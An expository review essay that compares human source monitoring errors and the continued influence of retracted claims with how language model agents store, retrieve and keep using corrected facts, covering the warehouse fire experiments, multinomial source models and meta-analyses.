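# Source monitoring errors and the continued influence of retracted information in people and language model agents

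## Two memory errors, and what memory means in people and in language models

People often remember a claim but forget where they learned it. They also keep reasoning from claims they know have been retracted. Psychologists call the first error a failure of *source monitoring*, which is judging where a memory came from. They call the second the *continued influence effect*, in which people who heard a retracted claim rely on it more than people who never heard it. Language model agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, often across many sessions. Many of these agents now keep notes about their users and their work, and they make errors that look much like both of these.

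A person reads a fictional news report about a warehouse fire, one message at a time. In an early message, there are oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. According to a later message, the warehouse held neither. When an experimenter asks what could have caused the fumes, the person still answers that it was the burning paint. The report comes from a laboratory experiment by the psychologists Johnson and Seifert, which Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated online in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

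Suppose a hypothetical agent helps an events firm plan a conference. In the first session, an account manager mentions that the client has about 50,000 to spend, and the agent saves the note "the client's budget is 50,000". In the second session, the manager writes that the figure was wrong and that the client never named a sum. In the third session, a colleague asks for a shortlist of venues, and the agent returns three, all priced to fit 50,000. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested a similar agent, which approved over-budget expenses because a figure in its memory was too high.

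### Claims, sources and withdrawals

The person who recognises the paint as something from the report has *item memory* for it, which is memory that something was said or seen, whatever its origin. *Source memory* is memory of where, when, how or from whom one learned the item, such as remembering that the paint came up in an early message and not in a chat with a neighbour. Experimenters test item memory by asking people whether an item is old or new, and source memory by asking whether it came from source A or source B. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, explain that a vague memory can be enough for the item test, but the source test needs a more complete one. A person can therefore remember a fact but forget its source, which is called *source amnesia*.

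A *retraction* is a later statement that an earlier claim was false or unsupported, with or without a replacement. The manager's second message is a retraction without a replacement, because it leaves the agent with no figure. An *update* is a later statement that an earlier claim, true when made, no longer holds. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 account of how ChatGPT maintains its memory, gives an example: a note that the user is going to Singapore in July should become, after the trip, a note that the user went. The old claim is still useful for understanding the past after an update (it explains why the user booked a flight in June), but after a retraction it is useful only for knowing what people once believed. The manager's message would have been an update if the client had set aside 50,000 and then cut the sum in March.

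Whether an error shows up depends on the question. A *direct question* asks about the claim or its retraction, such as "Was there paint in the warehouse?" or "What budget did the client give?" An *inference question* doesn't mention the claim, but the answer can draw on it. Examples are "What could have caused the fumes?" and the request for a shortlist of venues. An agent may well answer the direct question correctly ("the client has not named a budget") and then make the error in the shortlist.

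The definition of continued influence also includes a comparison. A single answer that mentions paint is very weak evidence of continued influence, because warehouses often contain paint and some people who never read about it will guess it anyway. Likewise, an agent that never received a figure might settle on venues at around 50,000 if conferences of that size usually cost about that much. Experimenters therefore compare people who read the claim and its correction with people who never read the claim, and often also with people who read the claim but no correction.

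Source errors and continued influence can each occur without the other. A source error assigns a claim to the wrong origin. The reader might recall hearing about the paint from a friend at the fire brigade. Or the reader might recall reading that the paint exploded, when the report only placed it in the closet and the reader inferred the explosion. That would be a lapse of *reality monitoring*, the part of source monitoring that separates what people produced themselves from what came from outside. An agent would make the corresponding error if it suggested 50,000 as a working guess and later treated the guess as the client's own figure. Source errors can occur even when the claim is true.

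Continued influence can occur without any confusion about sources. Connor Desai and Reimers report from the earlier literature that it occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction. Such a person can name the claim, the message it came from and the message that withdrew it, and still use the paint to explain the fumes. A good score on a source memory test therefore does not show that the person has stopped using the claim. But the two errors can contribute to each other. For example, someone who has forgotten that the 50,000 came from the account manager will not know that the news about the manager mixing up two clients applies to that figure.

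### Weights, context window and memory store

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one request to the next. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, call models "natively stateless", meaning that each run starts from the same trained network plus the text that arrives with the request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define a model's memory broadly, as any persistent state that was written during training or use, that the system can address later, and that then has a stable effect on the output. For an agent, such a state can be stored in three places.

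The *weights* are the numbers set by training, and they hold what the model has learned from its training text. Liang and colleagues describe this information as stored in probability distributions rather than precise factual records. A model can thus give Canberra as the capital of Australia without storing any particular sentence that said so. However, a model may reproduce passages word for word if they recur many times in the training text. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that recovered long stretches of training text from early models. The weights have no separate slot for a speaker or a date, so a model can identify who first made a claim only if the training text mentioned it.

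Our agent's weights would contain the 50,000 only if a developer trained the model on the conversation, and most agents aren't trained this way. The systems that *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) reviews all leave the weights unchanged. They store summaries and indexes as text, which the model rereads. This may be changing. The same paper proposes a network that writes a session into a model's weights in a single pass, and *Route to Remember* (2026) trains a user's history into the weights. Memory of that kind worked well for recent facts but less well as they aged, and the model could not detect when a fact had never been recorded.

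The *context window* is the text a model can read while producing an answer: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and tool results. The wording stays exact as long as the text is in the window. Each message also carries a role marker that labels it as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool. The marker is a crude speaker label, since a client email that the manager pastes into the chat gets the manager's marker. Messages have no dates unless a developer adds them. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models would reuse an earlier tool result or fetch a fresh one, depending on how much time had passed. Without timestamps, the models matched human preferences about as often as guessing would. With a timestamp on every message, the best model still scored below 65% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Later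 models may do better, but the experiment shows that giving a model dates doesn't ensure it uses them well. Zhang and colleagues warn that models can also fail to use the text itself, because they tend to make poor use of the middle of a long window.

The *memory store* is the set of records that the system keeps outside the model and later puts back into the context window. Products differ a lot in what their stores keep. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory of plain files. The command that creates a file takes a path and some text, with no field for a speaker or a date, and the directory listing in the documentation shows only sizes and paths. The model can look up next month who mentioned the 50,000 only if it writes that in a file now. Mem0's *Add Memory*, the documentation of a widely used memory product, describes a default in which a language model extracts facts from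 the conversation, and the store keeps the raw messages only if the developer asks for them. A Mem0 record has fields for the user, the agent and the session, and for the times at which the system created and last changed the record. Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* describes a system that summarises old messages for the context window but moves the full message history to a store that the agent can search.

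| Place | Exact wording | Speaker | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rarely, mostly for passages repeated in training | Only if the training text mentioned it | Only if the training text mentioned it |
| Context window | Yes, while the text is in the window | Role marker only | No |
| Store of extracted facts (Mem0's default) | No, a model rewords it | The user the record belongs to | When the system created or changed the record |
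| Store of files the model writes (Anthropic) | Whatever the model copies out | Only if the model writes it | Only if the model writes it |

Mem0's entries record less about a memory's source than they appear to. The user field identifies whose memory it is, which need not be the person who made the claim. The creation time is when the entry was written, so a remark made in June about a budget that lapsed in April is dated June. These fields fall short of proper *provenance*, meaning stored information about where a record came from and how it was altered. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, rate external stores as the strongest option for provenance and the model's weights as the weakest. That is surely right about what a designer could build, but the defaults provide less. In ChatGPT, for example, a saved memory can by design outlast the chat it came from. When OpenAI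 introduced the feature, it explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", and its current help pages still warn that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it.

### From a remark to a plan

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the working cycle of an agent's memory as two equations. At step $t$ the agent has an input $x_t$, a memory $M_t$ and goals $g_t$, and it takes the action

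$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, and $R$ is the search that fetches records. The memory then changes to

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t),$$

where $U$ is the procedure that writes to and tidies the memory, $o_t$ is what the environment returned and $r_t$ is any reward. Two features of this matter for the budget. The model never reads $M_t$ as a whole, only what $R$ brings back. And the agent's own action $a_t$ feeds into the next memory, so a plan built on a bad figure can become a record in its turn.

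In the first session the agent *writes* to memory. Either straight away or later, often in the background, a model also *consolidates*, rewriting raw conversation into shorter records. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the three corrections become a single record that the user prefers day before month. Losing the dates does no harm there. The manager's remark loses details that matter more when it is shortened to "the client's budget is 50,000", which omits "about", the manager's name and the day. Some systems are designed to drop such details. A prompt in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), modelled on Mem0, instructs the model to write each memory as one concise declarative sentence and to add no provenance metadata. Designers have a reason to want short records, and Kwon (2026) observes in *Explicit, Not Longer* that hedges,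 attributions and dates are exactly the words that do not contain the answer.

The manager's retraction goes through the same cycle, and the store determines whether it can replace the original figure. With Anthropic's tool, the model can open the file and replace the line, leaving no trace of the original figure in the file. Mem0 adds new records without overwriting old ones, so it would keep both the 50,000 and its correction.

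The next step is *retrieval*, in which the system typically searches for records that resemble the request. A search for venues might well return the budget record but miss a note that a figure the manager gave on Monday was a mistake. Finally, the agent *answers*. The retrieved records enter the context window word for word, though their wording differs from that of the original remarks, and the model writes its shortlist from them.

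An engineer who finds the agent still planning from 50,000 has at least four explanations to check. The retraction may never have reached the store, or it may have been stored but missed by the search. The model may have had both the figure and the retraction in its window and used the figure anyway. Or the agent may have corrected the budget record but kept an earlier plan priced at 50,000. That plan is a *derived record*, a stored conclusion, summary or plan that depends on another record. Only the third case resembles the person who remembers the correction and still blames the paint. In the other cases, the agent is like someone who never got the correction, or who got it but forgot to discard the old plan.

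*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information that influences a decision from the evidence that supports it, and points out that a false memory item can cause an action without being evidence for anything. The paper is about agents, but the description fits the reader's paint equally well.

### Exact transcripts and reconstructed memories

Unlike the lines of a transcript, a person's memories typically have no label of their origin, and the person works out where they came from using whatever details come to mind (Johnson and Mitchell, *Source Monitoring*). Retrieving a memory in the brain also opens a period in which it can be strengthened, weakened or revised, as Liang and colleagues note, whereas reading a text file does not change the file.

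This difference makes the comparison useful. When a person blames the paint, an experimenter can ask whether the person remembers the correction, but cannot inspect the memory at the moment of the answer. Nor can the experimenter have the same person read the report for the first time twice, once with the correction and once without it. With a model, the experimenter can save the entire context window, confirm that the retraction is in it word for word, delete the retraction, and run the same model again. If the model plans from 50,000 with the retraction intact in its window, a lost or garbled record cannot be the reason. The reason could still be that the model neglects the middle of the window, so the experimenter would also want to try the retraction in different positions.

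A person and an agent can make the same mistake for different reasons. Han and colleagues borrow terms such as episodic memory and consolidation for their survey of machine memory, but they caution that this is not evidence of cognitive equivalence. In source amnesia, for example, a distracted listener may fail to bind a fact to the person who stated it and so remember only the fact. An agent can lose the source because the developer prompted the model to leave it out. In continued influence, a reader who remembers the correction can give the same wrong answer as an agent whose search never found it, but a better search would help only the agent.

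## How people work out where a memory came from, and how they get it wrong

In their 1993 review *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the most influential account of how people infer where a memory came from when it isn't labelled with its source. They proposed that people use the qualities of the remembered experience to judge its source.

### Clues to a source

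Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, list the qualities that distinguish one event from another in memory, including shape, colour, smell, place, time, meaning, emotion and records of the mental operations involved. The reader of the warehouse report might remember seeing the word "paint" on a screen, which suggests it came from the report, or hearing a voice across a kitchen table, which suggests it came from the friend at the fire brigade. A memory of puzzling over how the fire spread suggests that the reader inferred it. Traces of effort matter most for reality monitoring, since imagining or inferring something usually takes more deliberate work than seeing it.

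People compare the details of a memory with what they expect from each possible source. In one of Mitchell and MacPherson's examples, a joke came from either Chris or Alex. Chris has the deeper voice, so a memory of a deep voice makes Chris the more likely source. Most of these judgements are quick heuristics that need no conscious reasoning, but some are slower. Someone may clearly remember a conversation, realise that they have never met the other person, and conclude that they imagined it. Johnson and colleagues also describe the standard of evidence as flexible. A vague sense that a story came from the newspaper is enough at dinner, but a witness in court should require stronger evidence.

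One heuristic people use is roughly "if I had seen that before, I would remember it better". In *Metacognition and false recognition in patients with frontal lobe lesions* (2004), some participants studied pictures and others studied only words. The memory test repeated all of its new words, so they felt familiar the second time because they had already appeared in the test. Among healthy people, those who had studied pictures wrongly recognised fewer of the repeated words than those who had studied only words, presumably because they expected a studied item to bring a picture to mind. Patients with frontal lobe damage made about as many false recognitions whichever they had studied, so they seem not to have used the heuristic.

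Vivid detail in a memory is good evidence that the event happened, but it doesn't prove it. Mitchell and MacPherson describe an experiment by Karanian and Slotnick in which true and false memories of an item's location produced similar activity in the parahippocampal cortex, a region that helps people remember places and context. Confident false memories produced more activity there than hesitant ones. People can also mistakenly attach details from one event to their memory of a related one. A reader who pictures a neighbour's garage while reading about the closet may later have a vivid visual memory of paint tins that the report never described.

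### Remembering a fact but not the episode

People with amnesia can make especially stark source errors. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a patient. A few minutes later she could supply details of it but denied that anyone had read her a story. She thought the details had come into her mind by chance. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) retells the case and describes an experiment that measured how often such errors occur.

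Two experimenters invented facts about real and made-up people, for example that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, and told them to eight patients with severe memory disorders. The patients could therefore have learned these facts only from the experimenters. The experimenters repeated each question after one or four others, so the delay was seconds or minutes. They also mixed in questions with well-known answers, such as which sport Babe Ruth played, so that "I read it in the newspaper" would be a sensible reply to some questions.

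The patients recalled about 30% of the invented facts. For 39% of the facts they recalled, they did not remember hearing the fact from either experimenter. They mostly said they had guessed or worked out the answer, but one patient, who correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats, claimed to have read it in a newspaper article.

A generally weak memory does not explain these errors. Schacter and colleagues read a longer list of facts to students, and those tested a week later recalled only 31% of them, about as few as the patients did. But the students attributed just 6% of the facts they recalled to a guess or a source outside the experiment, compared with 39% for the patients. They more often mixed up the two experimenters, doing so for 36% of recalled facts after a week, compared with 12% after 20 minutes. The comparison with the patients is imperfect because the two groups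 followed different procedures, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap at equal recall.

The patients also differed a lot from one another, and Schacter and colleagues suspected that the frontal lobes were involved. They ranked the patients on two tests that are sensitive to frontal damage: sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing, and listing words that begin with a given letter. Rank on these tests correlated at 0.74 with the rate of source amnesia, but not reliably with the number of facts recalled. The correlation came from eight people, and the researchers looked for it only after seeing the data. They then tried the task on four patients who sorted cards equally badly but had no severe amnesia. These patients recalled few facts, but never forgot the episode entirely, so frontal damage was not enough to cause this kind of source amnesia. Later work also distinguishes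 the effects of frontal damage from those of damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. According to *Control the source*, medial temporal damage harms both item and source memory, while frontal damage harms source memory and leaves item memory largely intact.

Source memory also declines in healthy old age. But older adults often recall fewer facts as well, so a poor score on sources might just reflect a poorer memory overall. To separate the two, Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1991), in *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging*, showed participants a videotape of a man and a woman reading out 40 invented facts, either in blocks of about a dozen or in random alternation. Some older participants saw the material extra times, until they recalled as many facts as the younger ones. With fact recall equal, older adults were worse than younger adults at remembering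 which speaker had read each fact in the blocked lists, but not in the random ones.

This pattern is surprising because blocks might be expected to make the task easier for everybody. A possible explanation is that blocks provide an extra clue, the point in the session at which a fact came up, and that younger people use it better. In *Source Memory*, Schacter, Osowiecki and colleagues (1994) mention a similar result from another laboratory, where older adults fell behind only when they had several clues to the source. Their own experiments tested a rival explanation, that older people struggle whenever one speaker is paired with many facts. Older adults still had poorer source memory when each of 32 facts had its own speaker, whom participants had to identify by age, sex, race, hat and glasses.

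### Familiarity with the wrong explanation

A person who has forgotten where a memory came from may still find its content familiar, and will tend to look for a reason. In 1989 Larry Jacoby and colleagues gave people a list of names and told them, truthfully, that nobody on it was famous. Later they mixed these names with new unknown names and some famous ones, and asked which people were famous. When the test came straight away, people could rule out the names they remembered from the list, and they called fewer of the listed names famous than of the new unknown names. When it came a day later, they called more of the listed names famous, because the names still felt familiar but people had forgotten why, and they took the familiarity as a sign that the person was famous.

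Familiarity with a name makes people more likely to answer "famous", while remembering that it came from the list makes them less likely to. Nobody who remembered the source had a reason to answer "famous", so the rise in those answers after a day must come from familiarity without memory of the source. In a companion experiment, people who read the list while doing a second task made the same error without waiting a day. Schacter and colleagues point to evidence that older adults' weaker source memory makes them more prone to false fame.

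Repetition also makes statements feel true, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The average rating of repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the other statements stayed about level. The usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and take the ease as a sign of truth. Remembering a statement's source can only partly counteract this effect. When Ian Begg and colleagues (1992) told people that certain speakers' statements were false, people later rated those statements as truer than ones they had never heard. Forgetting that a source was doubtful may also contribute to the sleeper effect, in which a message from such a source becomes more persuasive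 with time.

The illusory truth effect does not require a source error. Someone may correctly remember hearing a statement two weeks ago and still find it more believable because they heard it before.

### Borrowed ideas and suggested details

People sometimes mistake another person's idea for their own, an error known as unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied it in 1989 with groups of four people, who took turns naming members of a category such as musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall the examples they had given, and afterwards to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. Depending on the task, about 3% to 9% of responses repeated someone else's, even though participants had been told to avoid this. People borrowed most often from whoever had spoken just before them, perhaps because they were preparing their own answer and took in little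 about who was speaking.

The two tasks measure different failures. A person who recalls somebody else's "oboe" as their own has remembered the word but misjudged its source. When the task is to give new examples, a person who offers "oboe" may not remember that anyone said it, which is a failure of item memory. Some repeats will also be coincidence, because most categories have a few members that everybody thinks of.

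Eyewitnesses make a related error when they report seeing something that they only read or heard about afterwards. In a 1989 study by Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson, participants looked at a picture and then read a description of it. For some participants, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. On a yes-or-no test, these participants were more likely to say that they had seen those objects in the picture. The effect disappeared when other participants took a source test, in which they judged whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither.

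So the participants had kept enough information to tell the text from the picture, but had not used it when answering the yes-or-no question. Alternatively, they may have known that some objects came only from the text, but answered "yes" because they trusted it. Lindsay addressed this possibility in 1990 by warning people before the test that the account they had heard after the event was wrong and that they should report nothing from it. People still reported suggested details when the event and the account were close together in time and similar in presentation, but not when the two were easy to tell apart. In 1994, Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane also found that people can claim to have seen suggested items even on a source test. Asking about the source therefore helps only to the extent that people's memories of the two sources differ.

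### Separating memory from guessing

Raw scores on a source test mix memory with luck. With two speakers, a person who recognises a word but has no idea who said it will name the right speaker half of the time. To separate the two, Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, developed models that treat each answer as the end of a short chain of events, each with its own probability. Participants study words from source A and source B, then see these words mixed with new ones and answer "A", "B" or "new" to each. For a word that came from A, the probability of the answer "A" is

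$$P(\text{“A”}) = Dd + D(1-d)a + (1-D)bg.$$

The parameters are:

- $D$, the probability that the person recognises the word as one from the study list. This is item memory.
- $d$, the probability that the person remembers the source of a word they have recognised. This is source memory.
- $a$, the probability of guessing "A" for a word that the person recognises but whose source they do not remember.
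- $b$, the probability of guessing that a word was on the list when the person does not recognise it.
- $g$, the probability of then guessing "A" for that unrecognised word.

Each term is the probability of one route to the correct answer. The person remembers both the word and its source ($Dd$), remembers the word but guesses the source ($D(1-d)a$), or guesses both ($(1-D)bg$). The wrong answers are "B", with probability $D(1-d)(1-a) + (1-D)b(1-g)$, and "new", with probability $(1-D)(1-b)$.

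Suppose that Nora and Paul both have $D = 0.6$ and guess evenly between the speakers, so $a = g = 0.5$. Nora has good source memory ($d = 0.7$) and rarely claims to know a word that she does not recognise ($b = 0.2$). Paul has poor source memory ($d = 0.3$) and calls most unrecognised words old ($b = 0.8$). Their scores for words from A are

$$\text{Nora: } 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.42 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.55$$

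$$\text{Paul: } 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.55$$

Both get 55% right, and because they guess evenly, they would also get 55% of the words from B right. They differ in the mistakes they make.

| Out of 100 | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Words from A that they call "A" | 55 | 55 |
| Words from A that they call "B" | 13 | 37 |
| Words from A that they call "new" | 32 | 8 |
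| New words that they call "A" or "B" | 8 | 32 |

The last row assumes that they detect new words as new with the same probability, 0.6. In practice, a researcher starts with a table like this and finds the parameter values that fit it best. The data contain only six independent proportions (two for each of A, B and new words), so the researcher has to assume that some parameters are equal.

Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, measured how the similarity of two sources affects memory. They set $a$ equal to $g$ and gave both sources the same $D$ and $d$. Their 146 students heard 70 words, each from one of two speakers. Source memory $d$ was 0.82 when the speakers were a man and a woman, and 0.42 when both were men. Item memory $D$ changed much less, from 0.48 to 0.40. Johnson and colleagues' account predicts this, since two similar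 voices provide few details to tell them apart.

The students then took a second test, in which they heard each word in both voices before answering. For the two male speakers, $d$ rose from 0.42 to 0.65. Among students who had heard each word twice during study, it rose from 0.48 to 0.86. Many of the errors on the first test therefore involved details the students still had in memory but could not retrieve without a reminder.

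The model assumes that a person either remembers a source or does not, which is a strong simplification. Signal detection models assume instead that evidence for a source comes in degrees. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compares the two approaches in five experiments and finds them about equally valid for separating memory from bias. But in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, conclusions about ageing and hippocampal damage depended on whether memory was scored by raw accuracy or a multinomial model, and on which multinomial model was used.

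### Text that people wrote with an AI

For people who write with a chatbot, reality monitoring includes remembering which parts they came up with themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 adults to propose five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and in those cases could enter only text they copied from it. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had produced the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

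| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Forgetting alone cannot explain the 37.7%, because people who had forgotten and guessed evenly would have been right half of the time. Something must have drawn them towards the wrong answer, and it was probably the sentences they had written. The test showed people their sentences but not the original ideas, so someone who recognised their own writing may have concluded that the idea was theirs too. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that developing an idea makes people feel that they came up with it, which would have the same result. When asked, 58% of participants said that they had relied on writing style, such as tone, grammar or American spelling.

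If people inferred the idea's source from the sentence, this habit would also have raised their score when both the idea and the sentence were their own. The fall from 92.4% to 37.7% would then exaggerate how much they had forgotten. As a rough check, averaging over ideas of both origins largely cancels the bias, and gives about 65% correct when people wrote the sentence alone and 72% when they wrote it with AI. By that measure, using the chatbot for the sentence did not make people worse at telling whose idea it was. Mixing human and AI work seems to have misled people at least as much as it weakened their memory.

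Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a multinomial model. In the notation above, $D$ was 0.86, while $d$ was 0.39 for ideas and 0.62 for sentences. When people did not remember the source, they were slightly more likely to guess themselves for ideas and the AI for sentences. But the model used a single value of $d$ for all four combinations in the table, so it cannot separate the chatbot's effect on source memory from its effect on guessing.

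For AI ideas that they had written up alone, the participants rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

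## How continued influence is measured, and how large it is

Many measurements of continued influence use the warehouse fire story, which Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced in 1988, or one built like it.

### The warehouse fire task

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave the story to 64 students in a booklet with one short message per page, and told them not to turn back. Two groups read in message 5 of 13 that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One of these groups read a correction in message 6, which said the closet had been empty, and the other read the same correction in message 12. A control group read in message 5 that the closet was empty, and nothing later contradicted this.

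The students then summarised the story from memory and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. After that, they answered ten factual questions about the story and ten inference questions, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two questions checked whether they had noticed a correction. A coder scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in, and the researchers counted every mention of paint or gas cylinders that the student did not also describe as withdrawn.

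| Average per student | Corrected in message 12 | Corrected in message 6 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to paint or gas cylinders | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Inferences that blame carelessly stored materials | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Students who recalled the correction | 100% | 91% | n/a |

Both corrected groups mentioned the materials more often than the control group did, but the two did not differ reliably from each other. Leaving out the few students who forgot the correction did not change the pattern.

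In the first of five experiments in Johnson and Seifert's longer 1994 article, the corrected and control groups differed by $d = 1.52$. Here $d$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In a later experiment, 95% of people who read a plain correction could recall it, as could 75% of those who also read that arson had caused the fire.

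The effect seems to be real but smaller than the 1994 figure. In *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the first experiment online with 44 French speakers and found $d = 0.69$. The estimate is rough because the sample was small (the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.29), and they also changed the question format and the language.

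### How much of the influence is left

Johnson and Seifert's 1992 experiment had no group that read about the paint without a correction. It therefore shows that some influence remained, but not how much the correction removed. Measuring that takes three groups. Let $R$ be the average reliance on the claim among people who read it and then its retraction, $M$ the average among people who read the claim and no retraction, and $N$ the average among people who never read the claim. The share of the claim's influence that survives the retraction is

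$$\frac{R - N}{M - N}.$$

A value of 0 means the retraction removed all of the claim's influence, and a value of 1 means it removed none. A negative value means people overcorrected. A value above 1 means the retraction backfired and strengthened the claim's influence.

Suppose people mention the paint 5 times on average when nobody retracts it ($M$), 3 times after a retraction ($R$), and once when they never read about it ($N$). The index is $(3-1)/(5-1) = 0.5$, so half of the influence remains. If the story were about a paint shop, people who never read about the closet might mention paint 2.8 times. With the same $R$ and $M$, the index would fall to $(3-2.8)/(5-2.8) = 0.09$. In these experiments a retraction typically halves the references at best, but without $N$ we can infer little from this about how much influence remains.

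The index is unreliable when the claim had little influence to begin with. If $M$ is 1.5 and $N$ is 1, an error of 0.25 references in $R$ can move the index from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

Researchers also disagree about who should provide $N$. Connor Desai and Reimers ran two experiments, with 157 and 166 people, in which one group read the correction but not the original claim. The correction said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. This group blamed the paint about as often as the group that read both. Connor Desai and Reimers count this as continued influence and suggest that people recall the paint without recalling the retraction. Laurent and colleagues object that if the two groups score the same, the correction may have removed everything the original claim added.

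The index is about 0 with the correction-only group as $N$, but that group heard about the paint, so its answers don't show how often people would blame paint if nobody had mentioned it. Connor Desai and Reimers left out a group that heard nothing about paint or gas because they thought hardly anyone would bring them up unprompted. People in Johnson and Seifert's control group averaged one such reference each, though under looser scoring. An experiment with both kinds of control group would separate the effect of asserting a claim from the effect of only mentioning it.

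### Open and closed questions

Most of these experiments use open questions, which people answer in their own words. An answer counts only if the person spontaneously mentions the paint, so open questions miss people who half believe the claim but write about something else. The scoring rules also affect which answers count. Connor Desai and Reimers gave no point for the answer that the fire spread because there were "a lot of flammable things in the shop", since it did not specifically mention paint, gas or the closet. The person who wrote it may well have been thinking of the paint.

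In the closed version, people divided ten points among four explanations for each of six inference questions. One explanation involved the paint or gas, one involved arson, one was plausible but absent from the story, and one did not fit the story. This format measures how plausible people find the claim when they see it, and it can register partial belief. But it also reminds them of the claim and requires them to allocate all ten points. In Laurent and colleagues' replication, the control group gave the paint and gas explanations 15.8 of 60 points, close to the 15 an even split would give. The group that read the retracted claim gave them 21.7. Only the points above the control group's total are therefore evidence of influence.

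The question format can change the result. In the experiments with correction-only groups, the correction clearly reduced reliance on the paint when the questions were closed, but not when they were open. People also made errors about the correction when answering closed questions. In an earlier experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers asked what the closet had contained before the fire and offered four answers. Only 23% of people who had read a plain correction chose the right one, that it was empty. Across the experiments, just over half of the participants reported the correction when an open question asked for it, far fewer than in 1994. The researchers suspect that many remembered the correction but did not realise that the question was about it.

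### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give very different averages for continued influence, partly because the averages describe different comparisons. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people and reported all three comparisons. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) pooled 65 studies of how much corrections reduce belief in misinformation. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people to measure how much misinformation still influences people after a correction. The last two report correlations, $r$, which the table also converts to approximate values of $d$.

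| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the claim ($M$ against $N$) | Chan and colleagues | $d$ = 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Effect of the correction ($M$ against $R$) | Chan and colleagues | $d$ = 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Effect of the correction | Walter and Murphy | $r$ = 0.35 ($d$ ≈ 0.75) |
| Influence that remains ($R$ against $N$) | Chan and colleagues | $d$ = 0.75 to 1.06 |
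| Influence that remains | Walter and Tukachinsky | $r$ = −0.05 ($d$ ≈ 0.10 in size) |

The minus sign in the last row means that corrections did not fully remove the claim's effect. Dividing Chan and colleagues' figure for remaining influence by their figure for the claim's effect gives an index of about a third. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures are averages over different sets of experiments.

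The two estimates of remaining influence differ by a factor of about eight or ten. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of studies. Walter and Murphy found that corrections worked much better on misinformation that experimenters had made up ($r = 0.48$) than on misinformation from the real world ($r = 0.14$), so an average depends heavily on the proportion of each in the studies it includes. Walter and Tukachinsky's average is barely distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.045$). An average near zero can combine experiments with a large effect and experiments with none, so it doesn't show that continued influence is always tiny.

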